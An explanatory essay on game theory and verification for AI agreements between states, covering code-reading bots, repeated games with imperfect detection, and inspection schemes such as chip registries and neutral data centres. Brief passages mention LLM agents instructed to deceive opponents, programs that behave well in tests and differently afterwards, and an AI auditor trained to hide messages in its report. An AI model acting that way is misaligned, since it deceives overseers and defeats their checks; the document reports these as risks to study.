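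Newer models can also write proofs about programs. Duclaux and colleagues had agents based on Anthropic's Claude models write most of a formal treatment of DupocBot and similar programs, about 159,000 lines in roughly two months. A computer checked every proof. This suggests that reading and proving things about small, cleanly written programs will not be the main obstacle for long.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Over ten stages, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and then write a new one. The programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can gain by taking coins that belong to the other player.

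The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents but didn't score much better than them. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both other types. Selfish agents with readable programs therefore don't always cooperate.

The experiment also offers only weak evidence that programs can cooperate by reading each other's code. Each program played ten rounds against its opponent, so it could respond to past moves without reading the opponent's code. The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple strategies like tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

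### Strategies written in plain English

Glass's experiment comes closer to testing transparency alone, because players have no history to rely on. One player (the dictator) has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. Each strategy is a short text, and the dictator's decision can depend on the other player's text. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and worked out what the dictator's strategy required.

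Each pair of strategies met twice, swapping roles. Each player's payoff is the logarithm of one plus the amount it receives, so extra money is worth less to a player that already has a lot. Together, the two meetings form a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7.55, R = 6.87, P = 4.11 and S = 3.43. Nine strategies took part, and the table shows the top three and the bottom two.

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
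|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who are too generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.43 |

Six of the nine strategies, including Generous and Selfish, were weakly dominated, but the top three were not. Glass concludes that conditional cooperation does well when agents can inspect each other's strategies, but notes that no strategy is weakly dominant once others can submit anything. As with programs, this is because someone could write a strategy that singles out any particular text.

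The payoffs are also favorable to cooperation. Exploiting a player who shares adds only 0.68 to the exploiter's payoff, while mutual sharing is worth 2.76 more than mutual taking. With the payoffs used for the programs above, the two gains are equal.

The result also depended on the judge. The texts of two Mirrors are consistent with both sharing and both taking, and the judge chose sharing. DupocBot provably cooperates with its copy, whereas Mirror's cooperation depends on how a particular model interprets an ambiguous rule. Two other leading models re-judged all 81 pairings and agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of them. That is impressive, but a state whose survival was at stake could not accept an error in every 30 or 40 cases.

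Even agents that cooperate conditionally sometimes fought each other. An agent called Cooperation coalition refuses to share with Generous, which always shares, because unconditional generosity rewards exploiters. Another agent, Chivalry, punishes any agent that refuses to share with Generous, so Chivalry and Cooperation coalition took from each other. Similarly, states whose agents all favour peace could still clash over which third parties deserve protection.

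### Would it work between states?

Suppose two states each have a DupocBot that controls whether they arm, and they show each other its code. A DupocBot's proof applies only to the code it examined, so each state needs to know that its rival is running that code.

Suppose a state shows a DupocBot but secretly runs a defector, and its rival's program detects the swap in time with probability v. The cheating state expects 3(1 − v) + v, or 3 − 2v, compared with 2 for honesty, so honesty is better only if v is above 50%. If successful cheating brought a decisive strategic advantage worth 100 instead of 3, v would have to be above about 99%. Whether inspectors could verify real AI systems anywhere near this reliably is a question outside game theory.

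Even if the code is genuine, it controls only the systems connected to it. A government could let the inspected program run its declared data centres while another system or a general gave different orders elsewhere. The rival's proof about the program would still be valid, but it would not show what the government would do. To rule this out, the government would have to show that it had no other means of acting and that its leaders could not overrule the program. Few governments would give up that much control over their own defence.

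The states could at least write the program that makes the final decision in simple code. DupocBot gives them a reason to, because it defects against any program it can't analyse. But if the program relies on a neural network to judge, for example, whether satellite images show preparations for an attack, a proof about the code is only as reliable as the states' knowledge of the network. Testing the network gives limited assurance because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, a program that can tell a test from the real situation can behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

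States might try a looser version of the same idea with human institutions. Critch and colleagues imagine two organisations that inspect each other's rules, culture and staff. Each is already willing to cooperate if it knows the other will, so a shared statement of the findings could be enough for both to cooperate. They also warn that organisations that cooperate only because they know too little to expect betrayal could, like two CupodBots, turn on each other once they become transparent. But a government's rules are a far less reliable guide to its behaviour than source code is to a program's, and new leaders can change them. Barasz and colleagues don't think their theorems apply straightforwardly to governments.

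Sharing code can also harm the state that shares it. Code that controls weapons or plans operations might reveal what the state would attack, what it can detect and how an enemy could deceive it. Japan faced a similar problem before its 1904 war with Russia, when it could not have proved its strength without giving away its plans. Complete access to a neural network would let a rival search at leisure for inputs that make the network fail.

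A state could keep its military software secret and reveal only a small program that determines whether the state honours an agreement. Its rival would still need evidence that this program controlled the state's forces and data centres. To get that evidence, the rival would have to inspect the systems the state wanted to hide.

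## Why does cooperation break down when cheating is hard to detect?

Two states that refuse to open their software to each other can still watch each other's actions. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can cooperate as long as the other does and threaten to stop if the other cheats. This requires no court, mediator or shared code. But the threat deters a state only if it expects its rival to notice cheating soon.

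### Cooperation without an enforcer

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in every round. After each round, they play another with probability δ. Both use grim trigger, the strategy from RAND's model of the AI race, so each cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round.

If δ is 0.8, a state that keeps cooperating expects 2 now, 0.8 × 2 from the next round, 0.8² × 2 from the one after and so on, which adds up to 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. A state that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Defecting gains 1 immediately and costs 4 later. In general, cooperating is worth R / (1 − δ) and defecting is worth T + δP / (1 − δ), so the threat works if

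δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, δ must be at least 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues used a δ of 0.8 when they tested language models in repeated games.

Cooperation also depends on the states not knowing which round will be the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, because no one could be punished later. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. An agreement to hold back could unravel in this way if leaders could predict exactly when AGI would end their competition.

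The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that players who care enough about the future can sustain any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player more than it could guarantee itself. A state can guarantee itself 1 here by always defecting. The theorem therefore covers both steady cooperation and a deal in which A defects every third round while B keeps cooperating, which gives A an average of 2.33 and B 1.33. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

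Cooperation isn't dominant either, since the best reply to a rival that always defects is to defect. The table shows the value of the whole repeated game when δ is 0.8.

| A state's own strategy | Rival uses grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 10 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

These are the payoffs of a trust game. Of these two strategies, a state should choose grim trigger if it is more than 25% sure that its rival has chosen it too. If S were −3, the state would have to be more than 57% sure. S affects whether a state should start cooperating, but it doesn't appear in the condition for δ because a state that cheats on a cooperator can't be exploited in that round.

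### When nobody notices

Now suppose that a state notices its rival's defection only with probability q, the detection probability, and that cooperation ends only if it does. This could happen if the rival secretly builds weapons and the harm comes later. Cheating still gains T − R at once, but the later loss of δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) now occurs only with probability q. Cooperation survives if

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

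When δ is 0.8, q must be at least 0.25 for cooperation to hold. When δ is 0.5, q must be 1, so cooperation fails if even one defection in a thousand goes unnoticed. The threshold is the same for a player who cheats in every round until the rival notices. With δ at 0.8 and q at exactly 0.25, that player expects a payoff of 10, the same as a cooperator.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose cheating always comes to light, but only after the cheater has collected 3 in each of k rounds. Cooperation then survives if

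δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

At a δ of 0.8, three rounds of cheating followed by permanent punishment are worth 9.9, slightly less than the 10 from cooperating. Four rounds are worth 10.9, which is more than cooperating yields.

| Continuation probability | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating | Most rounds of cheating before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 6 |
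| 0.8 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 |

If a round is a year and the competition has a 20% chance of ending each year, inspectors have about three years to expose a cheat. If AI progress raises that chance to 50%, they have one year. More frequent inspections make the deadline easier to meet but don't extend it.

### Agreements that ask for more

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, show that deeper agreements need stronger punishments. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to equal cuts, and each threatens to raise its tariffs temporarily if the other cheats. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the threat of two periods of high tariffs can protect a 5% cut. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent punishment can't support a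 cut of more than about 37%.

The detection formula also implies that a larger gain from cheating requires a higher probability of detection, q, to sustain cooperation. If the gain from cheating, T − R, doubles to 2 while the benefit of cooperating, R − P, stays at 1, the required q at a δ of 0.8 doubles to 50%.

Downs and colleagues argue that states usually comply with treaties despite weak enforcement because most of the treaties they sign require little of them. They were answering scholars who had concluded from this compliance that enforcement matters little. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Later treaties required deep cuts, and START reduced the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30%. But Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as deep cooperation, because the collapse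 of Soviet power had already changed what the two sides would have built without a treaty.

The Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars was more ambitious and had far more violations. Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly, and its cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. For deterrence, q should be the share of violations that a state both detects and answers. If it detects half and acts on half of those, q is 25%, the minimum for deterrence when δ is 0.8.

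### False alarms

Monitoring can also report cheating that never happened. Suppose this occurs in 5% of the rounds in which both states cooperate, and that any alarm ends cooperation for good. With δ at 0.8, the value of cooperating, V, satisfies

V = 2 + 0.8 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 5),

which makes V about 9.2 instead of 10. If f is the false-alarm rate and q is the chance of an alarm when a state cheats, cooperation now survives if

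q ≥ f + (1 − δ(1 − f))(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

With a false-alarm rate f of 5%, the required q rises from 0.25 to 0.35, or two percentage points for each point of false alarms. The first point is needed because cheating has to raise the chance of an alarm above its usual level. The second is needed because cooperation that may end by accident is worth less, so a cheater has less to lose.

Permanent punishment is wasteful if many of the alarms are false. If a temporary punishment still deters cheating, a better rule is to defect for a fixed number of rounds and then resume cooperating. The table keeps δ at 0.8 and the false alarm rate at 5%.

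| Chance of an alarm when a state cheats | Shortest punishment that deters cheating | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Permanent | 9.2 |
| 50% | 5 rounds | 9.4 |
| 90% | 2 rounds | 9.7 |

Better detection thus makes agreements more forgiving as well as safer.

The classic analysis of such temporary punishments, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), considers a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output but can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output.

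In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, so each price war follows a fall in demand. The firms still fight these price wars because, if low prices stopped leading to them, each firm would gain by overproducing and the cartel would collapse. Once the others have started competing, a firm that kept restricting its output alone would lose money.

Green and Porter think the American rail freight industry of the 1880s may have worked like this. In an example with similar numbers, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year. These price wars keep the cartel going, though an observer might mistake them for its collapse. Riezman's *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information* applies the idea to governments, which can cheat on tariff agreements through forms of protection that others can't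 observe. In that model, countries use trigger strategies based on imports.

An arms agreement would be harder to run this way. Two governments would have to start arming again over an alarm both believed to be false, then stop on schedule. A price war leaves the firms much as they were, but weapons and AI models built during a punishment period remain afterwards. Green and Porter also assume an industry that is stable over time, which poorly describes competition over AI.

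### Mistakes and misunderstandings

Cooperation depends heavily on whether both sides know when an act has looked aggressive. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) study a repeated trust game between states in which a peaceful act sometimes looks aggressive to the other side. Each state is either normal or always aggressive, and neither knows which type it faces. The states learn about each other from what they see, but they care only about the current round, so the threat of future punishment plays no part.

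Two normal states, which both want peace, eventually settle into it if both know about every misperception. Suppose A acts peacefully but B sees aggression. If A knows what B saw, it understands why B becomes hostile and can keep making peaceful moves until B sees one correctly. If only B knows what it saw, A takes B's hostility as evidence that B is the aggressive type and responds in kind. Under some conditions, one such error in the first round leads to permanent conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar pattern over Taiwan, where the American and Chinese defence ministers each said in 2022 that their own side respected the status quo and the other side was changing it.

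More accurate perception doesn't necessarily help cooperation. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is the aggressive type. If A misreads 5% of peaceful acts as aggressive, one apparent act of aggression raises this estimate to 69%. If A misreads only 1% of them, the estimate rises to 92%, because A has less reason to suspect a mistake. In a version where states remember only the latest events, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the share of time spent in conflict doesn't fall to zero even as errors become extremely rare, because each error takes longer to overcome. These results are a reason to use monitoring whose findings, including false alarms, are visible to both sides.

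Tit for tat, which copies the rival's last move, also handles errors badly. If state A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A cooperates, then A defects while B cooperates, and they keep alternating until another error changes the pattern. Each state's payoff meanwhile averages 1.5 per round instead of 2. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies using tournaments, simulations and theory.

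One remedy is generosity, which means sometimes letting a defection go unpunished. It was highly effective against strategies that had not adapted to errors. Contrition did even better against strategies that had adapted. A contrite state that defects by accident accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, which restores mutual cooperation quickly and doesn't invite exploitation. The third remedy, a strategy called Pavlov that changes its move whenever its last payoff was low, was not robust.

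Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a decision, such as a commander acting without orders. A government can apologise for such an error once it finds out. Contrition is less useful against false alarms, because a state that did nothing wrong doesn't know it has anything to apologise for. Generosity can help in both cases, but every violation a state lets pass lowers the effective q.

Real arms races involve several kinds of error at once. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, lists deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke simulated states that try to slow an arms race through their actions instead of formal talks. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a move of this kind in 1985. The United States would temporarily halve its nuclear forces, for example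 by piling 20 metres of earth over half of its Minuteman missile silos, and would make the cut permanent if the Soviet Union followed within six weeks.

Some of the simulated rivals respond with "cautious reciprocity", answering a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. Suppose both sides have been adding four missiles a turn and A stops. If B is cautious, it adds two, halfway between A's last move and its own. If A expected B to stop, it may take this for a refusal, especially if it overestimates what B builds. The simulation biases how the states see each other's moves. Downs and Rocke note that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible, while a smaller one would have been historically naive.

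### Fines

Returning to mutual defection hurts both sides, whereas a fine can fall on the cheater alone. If an enforcer imposes a fine of F for each defection it detects, cheating on a cooperator brings no expected gain as long as qF is at least T − R, where q is the chance of detection. When T − R is 1, a fine of 1 is enough if detection is certain, but the fine has to be at least 5 if the chance of detection is one in five.

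Cooperation is dominant only if the cheater also compensates its victim. If the victim's payoff before compensation, S, is −3, the compensation must exceed 4 when detection is certain and 4 / 0.2 = 20 when the chance of detection is one in five.

False alarms raise these amounts again. If the enforcer also fines an innocent state in 5% of rounds, the fine must be at least 1 / (0.2 − 0.05), or about 6.7. But if each mistaken fine goes to the other state and both states are equally likely to be wrongly accused, the payments cancel out on average and cooperation is still worth 2 a round. This is an advantage over the price wars in Green and Porter's model, where firms can't tell who might have cheated, so they can't punish one firm alone.

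Without an outside enforcer, a state won't pay a fine larger than what it would lose by refusing. If refusal ends cooperation for good and δ is 0.8, that loss is 4. Even a fine of 4 deters cheating only if q is at least 25%, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Voluntary fines can therefore prevent a breakdown in cooperation, but they can't make up for weaker detection.

Experimental evidence also suggests that rare punishment is ineffective. Sousa (2010) found that sanctions failed to promote cooperation in a public goods game, a many-player relative of the prisoner's dilemma, when free-riders were unlikely to be punished. The formula predicts this result if the penalty is too small to make up for the low chance of enforcement.

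### One hidden breakthrough

All these methods assume that the victim can still punish the cheater later. But states may race for technologies such as advanced AI that could give them "a sudden, significant increase" in capabilities, as *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) puts it. If a single undetected defection brought a decisive strategic advantage, the victim could not punish the cheater afterwards.

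Suppose an undetected defection gives the cheater w in that round and every later one, while a detected defection brings the usual 3 followed by permanent mutual defection. Cooperation then requires

q ≥ (w − R) / (w − (1 − δ)T − δP).

| What an undetected defection brings | Required q if δ = 0.8 | Required q if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 once, as in the ordinary game | 25% | 1% |
| 3 in every round | 63% | 51% |
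| 20 in every round | 97% | 95% |
| 100 in every round | 99.4% | 99% |

In the ordinary game, a state that cares more about the future needs less monitoring to keep it honest, because it has more to lose. But when cheating can bring permanent victory, caring about the future also makes that victory more attractive, so a high discount factor (δ) hardly helps. Cheating must also be detected before the project succeeds, because exposing it afterward changes nothing.

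The size of w is in dispute. If Fearon is right that AI is unlikely to defeat a nuclear deterrent, a breakthrough might bring only a temporary gain, and later punishment could still work, as long as leaders believed this.

An agreement could still work if the breakthrough needs long preparations that inspectors might find. Suppose inspectors have a 25% chance of exposing a secret project in each round. Their chance of finding it before completion would be about 97% if the project took 12 rounds, but only 58% if it took three. The agreement therefore has to prohibit the preparations as well as the finished system, and the response has to come early enough to stop the project.

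Such sensitive monitoring would make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a state thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival has a secret project. Its monitoring would catch 97% of such projects, but would also raise an alarm in 5% of cases where none exists. After an alarm, the chance that the project is real is only about 16%. The state would have to decide whether to abandon a working agreement, or even sabotage its rival's data centres, over an alarm that was probably false.

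## How far can promises about AI be verified?

To verify a state's promise about AI, inspectors have to show that the state runs its declared data centres within the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. Researchers have worked out fairly detailed plans for checking declared data centres. Ruling out hidden ones is closer to the old problem of looking for secret weapons factories.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turns these tasks into four checks. Inspectors must establish whether the declared computers did what the state says they did, whether that work complied with the rules, whether the same computers did anything else, and whether there are other computers. A state that cheats has to get past only one check and will pick the weakest. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation at each of the first three checks but only a 40%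 chance of finding a hidden data centre, their chance of catching a violation of the agreement is about 40%.

### Checking a declared data centre

The plans focus on chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity has too many other uses. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a scheme that lets a state prove what its chips have been doing without showing anyone its data. With some details from Baker and colleagues, it would work roughly like this:

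1. Each state declares its large AI data centres. Inspectors count the chips and check their identification numbers, and both sides monitor the gates so that no chips leave unnoticed.
2. Engineers install simple recording devices on the network cables. From the data passing through, each device computes a fingerprint, which is a short string of characters. Changing the data would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the data from the fingerprint alone.
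3. The state keeps the original data and declares what each computing job was.
4. Inspectors select some jobs. The state sends the data for those jobs, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. If the data produce the same fingerprints as before, the state hasn't altered them.
5. Computers in the neutral centre repeat parts of each job and run tests on it, for example to see whether a training run exceeded an agreed size. Only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" leaves the building.

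Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every record. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Reporting each check only as a pass or fail also protects the state's secrets, because a thousand such results reveal at most 1,000 bits of information, while a large AI model takes up many billions.

The third check, for extra work on declared computers, compares the computing time used with the time needed for declared jobs. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If power meters suggest that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared jobs account for only 6.8 million chip-hours, the missing 400,000 are equivalent to about 560 chips running secretly for the whole month. Real measurements would be less exact, so small violations could fall within the margin of error.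 Baker and colleagues therefore limit their plan to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

There are two main ways to record what the chips do. One uses Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips that runs an approved program on data neither side can read. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined for confidential safety tests. But rivals may not trust each other's chips. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could hack current versions of Confidential Computing.

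The other way is to use separate devices, as in step 2. These can be much simpler than AI chips, so an older factory could make them while both sides watched. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install them within months, whereas a new security feature in the chips would take years to spread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing such a device where a data centre connects to the outside world, which would leave far fewer cables to watch. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results of a secret project out on a disk.

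Separate devices seem better for rivals, since neither side has to trust a chip it can't examine. But someone still has to write the tests, and automated tests sometimes give unclear results. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could then look at selected data inside the neutral centre and send out a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that people outside can see. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, in extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years afterwards.

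### Looking for hidden data centres

Recording devices only reveal what happens in buildings that have them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an AI race between governments could continue in secret at other sites. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a state should be if a perfect system covers 80% of its rival's computing hardware. It should probably be very worried if the other 20% is enough for a forbidden project, because a cheat would use the unmonitored hardware and the chance of detection would be less than 80%.

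*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes monitoring the factories that make AI chips and registering every powerful chip with an international body. The registry would have to be very accurate. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that there were a few million leading AI chips. If there are three million, losing track of 0.1% leaves 3,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for what Baker and colleagues consider a large-scale project. If the agreement covered only projects with at least 100,000 chips, inspectors could lose track of 3%, or 90,000 chips, without missing a covered project. The higher threshold makes counting much easier, but it allows any project with fewer than 100,000 chips.

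States would also use satellites, spies, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they are less likely to work when few people know the secret. If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. As AI agents take over more research, a secret project may need fewer people, which would weaken one of the few methods that states could use today.

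Hidden projects should also get easier over time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given system every year, a secret cluster with an eighth of the power needed today would be big enough in three years. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing power could hold indefinitely. They think verification can give states early knowledge of what the most advanced systems can do, and time to prepare defences before such systems spread.

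### How soon could this work?

Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreement states could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
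| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These estimates already assume that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work. Even so, the "yes" for data centres seems optimistic. Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually become confident in verification, but they expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until research advances substantially. The gateway device proposed in June 2026 was only a schematic design.

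Some parts of the plan are much closer to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year to prepare, while joint monitoring of data centre gates would take less than two. Monitoring the gates has a precedent in the START treaty, under which inspectors continuously monitored certain sites. AI may also speed up the software work, since AI agents have already written long computer-checked proofs about programs.

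Weapons are the hardest case. Inspectors can return to a data centre, but a drone moves, and its crew may be able to change its software after an inspection. The model that guides it may also be small enough to train without a large data centre. Few armies would let a rival study how their weapons choose targets. Harack and colleagues are even more pessimistic about cyberweapons, which states can develop and store in complete secrecy.

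### When inspections help an enemy

Inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also learn things that would help their own state win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states make so few arms control agreements. In their model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly arm. A needs a good enough chance of catching B, but must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement.

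B has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is what B risks losing, and the right side is what it could gain. As before, δ is the weight on the next period and q is the detection probability. B's secret programme costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ in each period. W is the value of B's position if the programme succeeds, V is what B gets if the agreement collapses, and S is what both parties together save from an agreement.

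In the earlier example, A and B divide a stream worth 1,000, and war is worth 550 to A and 350 to B, so an agreement saves them 100. If δ is 0.9, λ is 20%, k is 10, and new weapons would raise the value of B's position to 750, B has no reason to cheat when q is at least 61%. If A's spies can achieve that on their own, the agreement needs no inspections.

If they can't, B has to let inspectors in. Suppose what the inspectors learn makes war more valuable to A and less valuable to B by the same amount. In this example, an agreement is possible only if that amount is no more than about 31. If it is larger, no division of the 1,000 satisfies both A, which could exploit what it has learned, and B, which could expel the inspectors and start arming.

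| Inspections | Chance of catching B | Shift in A's favour | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 | No, B would cheat |
| Light | 50% | 10 | No, B would cheat |
| Thorough, with few other secrets nearby | 80% | 20 | Yes |
| Thorough, with many other secrets nearby | 80% | 60 | No, A would exploit what it learned |

If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. B could let A see everything, so A would know at once if B began to arm and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. This is encouraging for AI, where the gains from cheating may be enormous, but only if inspectors can watch closely without learning other secrets.

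Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this contributed to the war in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept broad limits without inspections. The great powers limited only large warships, which they could monitor through spies. Even so, the United States missed many Japanese violations. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could watch without the other's help. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception. It included inspections because both sides thought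 these would reveal relatively few of their secrets.

The trade-off appeared in very different settings, which suggests it matters, but these cases don't prove that it is usually decisive. Its severity depends on what inspectors have to look at and what else is nearby. A ban on making nuclear material is easier to verify than a ban on turning it into bombs, because the material comes from a few large plants, while the bomb work could happen on many military bases. Similarly, the training of large AI models should be easier to inspect than everything armies do with them.

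Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can visit the facilities later. This separation is already incomplete. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that a Claude model was running in a Top Secret environment to help the American government evaluate nuclear risks.

Rivals sometimes accept close inspections. In a book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreement possible. States that expect their rival to deceive them may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If so, it would make sense to have verification equipment ready before such an opportunity.

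### The arms control dead zone

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how the civilian uses of a military technology affect the prospects for cooperation. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Because civilian and military AI are so alike and so widespread, inspectors would have to look very closely and would learn a great deal about a country's armed forces, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the rest of them.

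Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They think inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. By contrast, Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing such secrets.

Harack's argument is stronger for data centres. If the neutral centre works as planned, inspectors can get an answer about a model without seeing it, a possibility that Vaynman and Volpe mention only in a footnote. But nobody has shown that the centre would withstand an attack by a major power's intelligence services. The dead zone argument still looks right for weapons.

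Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. The United States and the Soviet Union once did something similar with missiles, though for other reasons. In the early 1960s, they deployed long-range nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

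To do the same for AI, the leading states and companies would form a cartel with common rules. Military AI systems might have to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and make decisions in a way people can understand. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that accepted the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear technology.

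Companies might join because governments are valuable customers, or because they could lose access to markets if they stayed out. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments could also make joining easier by providing enforcement and tools for detecting violations.

The cartel's weakness is that a watermark can show that a system is military, but its absence doesn't show that a system is civilian. A state that wants to deceive its rivals will leave the watermark off, so inspectors will still have to search for hidden military systems. Civilian products can also become weapons quickly, as commercial drones did in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

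Vaynman and Volpe accept that a cartel could work only if cheating brought only a small, short-lived advantage and the rules didn't expose companies' secrets. They also assume that being first to AGI wouldn't let a state eliminate its rivals. The cartel therefore seems better suited to drones and targeting software than to a race for superintelligence.

### Could an AI be the inspector?

An AI could examine far more material than a human inspector, and engineers could erase its memory afterwards. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how this might work. Two organisations agree on an AI auditor and a list of questions. The auditor reads all of one organisation's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It writes a report for both sides that states its conclusions, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operators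 then delete the data.

An AI auditor could improve on the fixed tests in the neutral data centre because it can follow up on something odd, as a human would. But its report would need strict limits. Several pages of free text could leak much more information than a pass or fail, either by accident or because someone had trained the auditor to hide messages in the report.

Forethought considers this one of the harder technologies in its collection, because the most useful versions would have to be very reliable. A state that wants to cheat can give the auditor forged records, perhaps written by another AI. Forethought suggests starting with a prototype for telling real surroundings from fake ones, and with ordinary legal and financial audits, where mistakes do less damage than in arms control.

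The two sides also have to agree on whose AI to use. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons, Pakistan worried that the Americans could use it to disable the weapons. Harack and colleagues note that no method available at the time could settle this doubt. An AI auditor built by a rival would raise the same suspicion, and its behaviour is much harder to check than a simple recording device's.

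Each side could supply its own auditor. Suppose each auditor catches 90% of violations, accuses an innocent state 5% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the other.

| What counts as an alarm | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either auditor reports a violation | 99% | About 10% |
| Both auditors report a violation | 81% | 0.25% |

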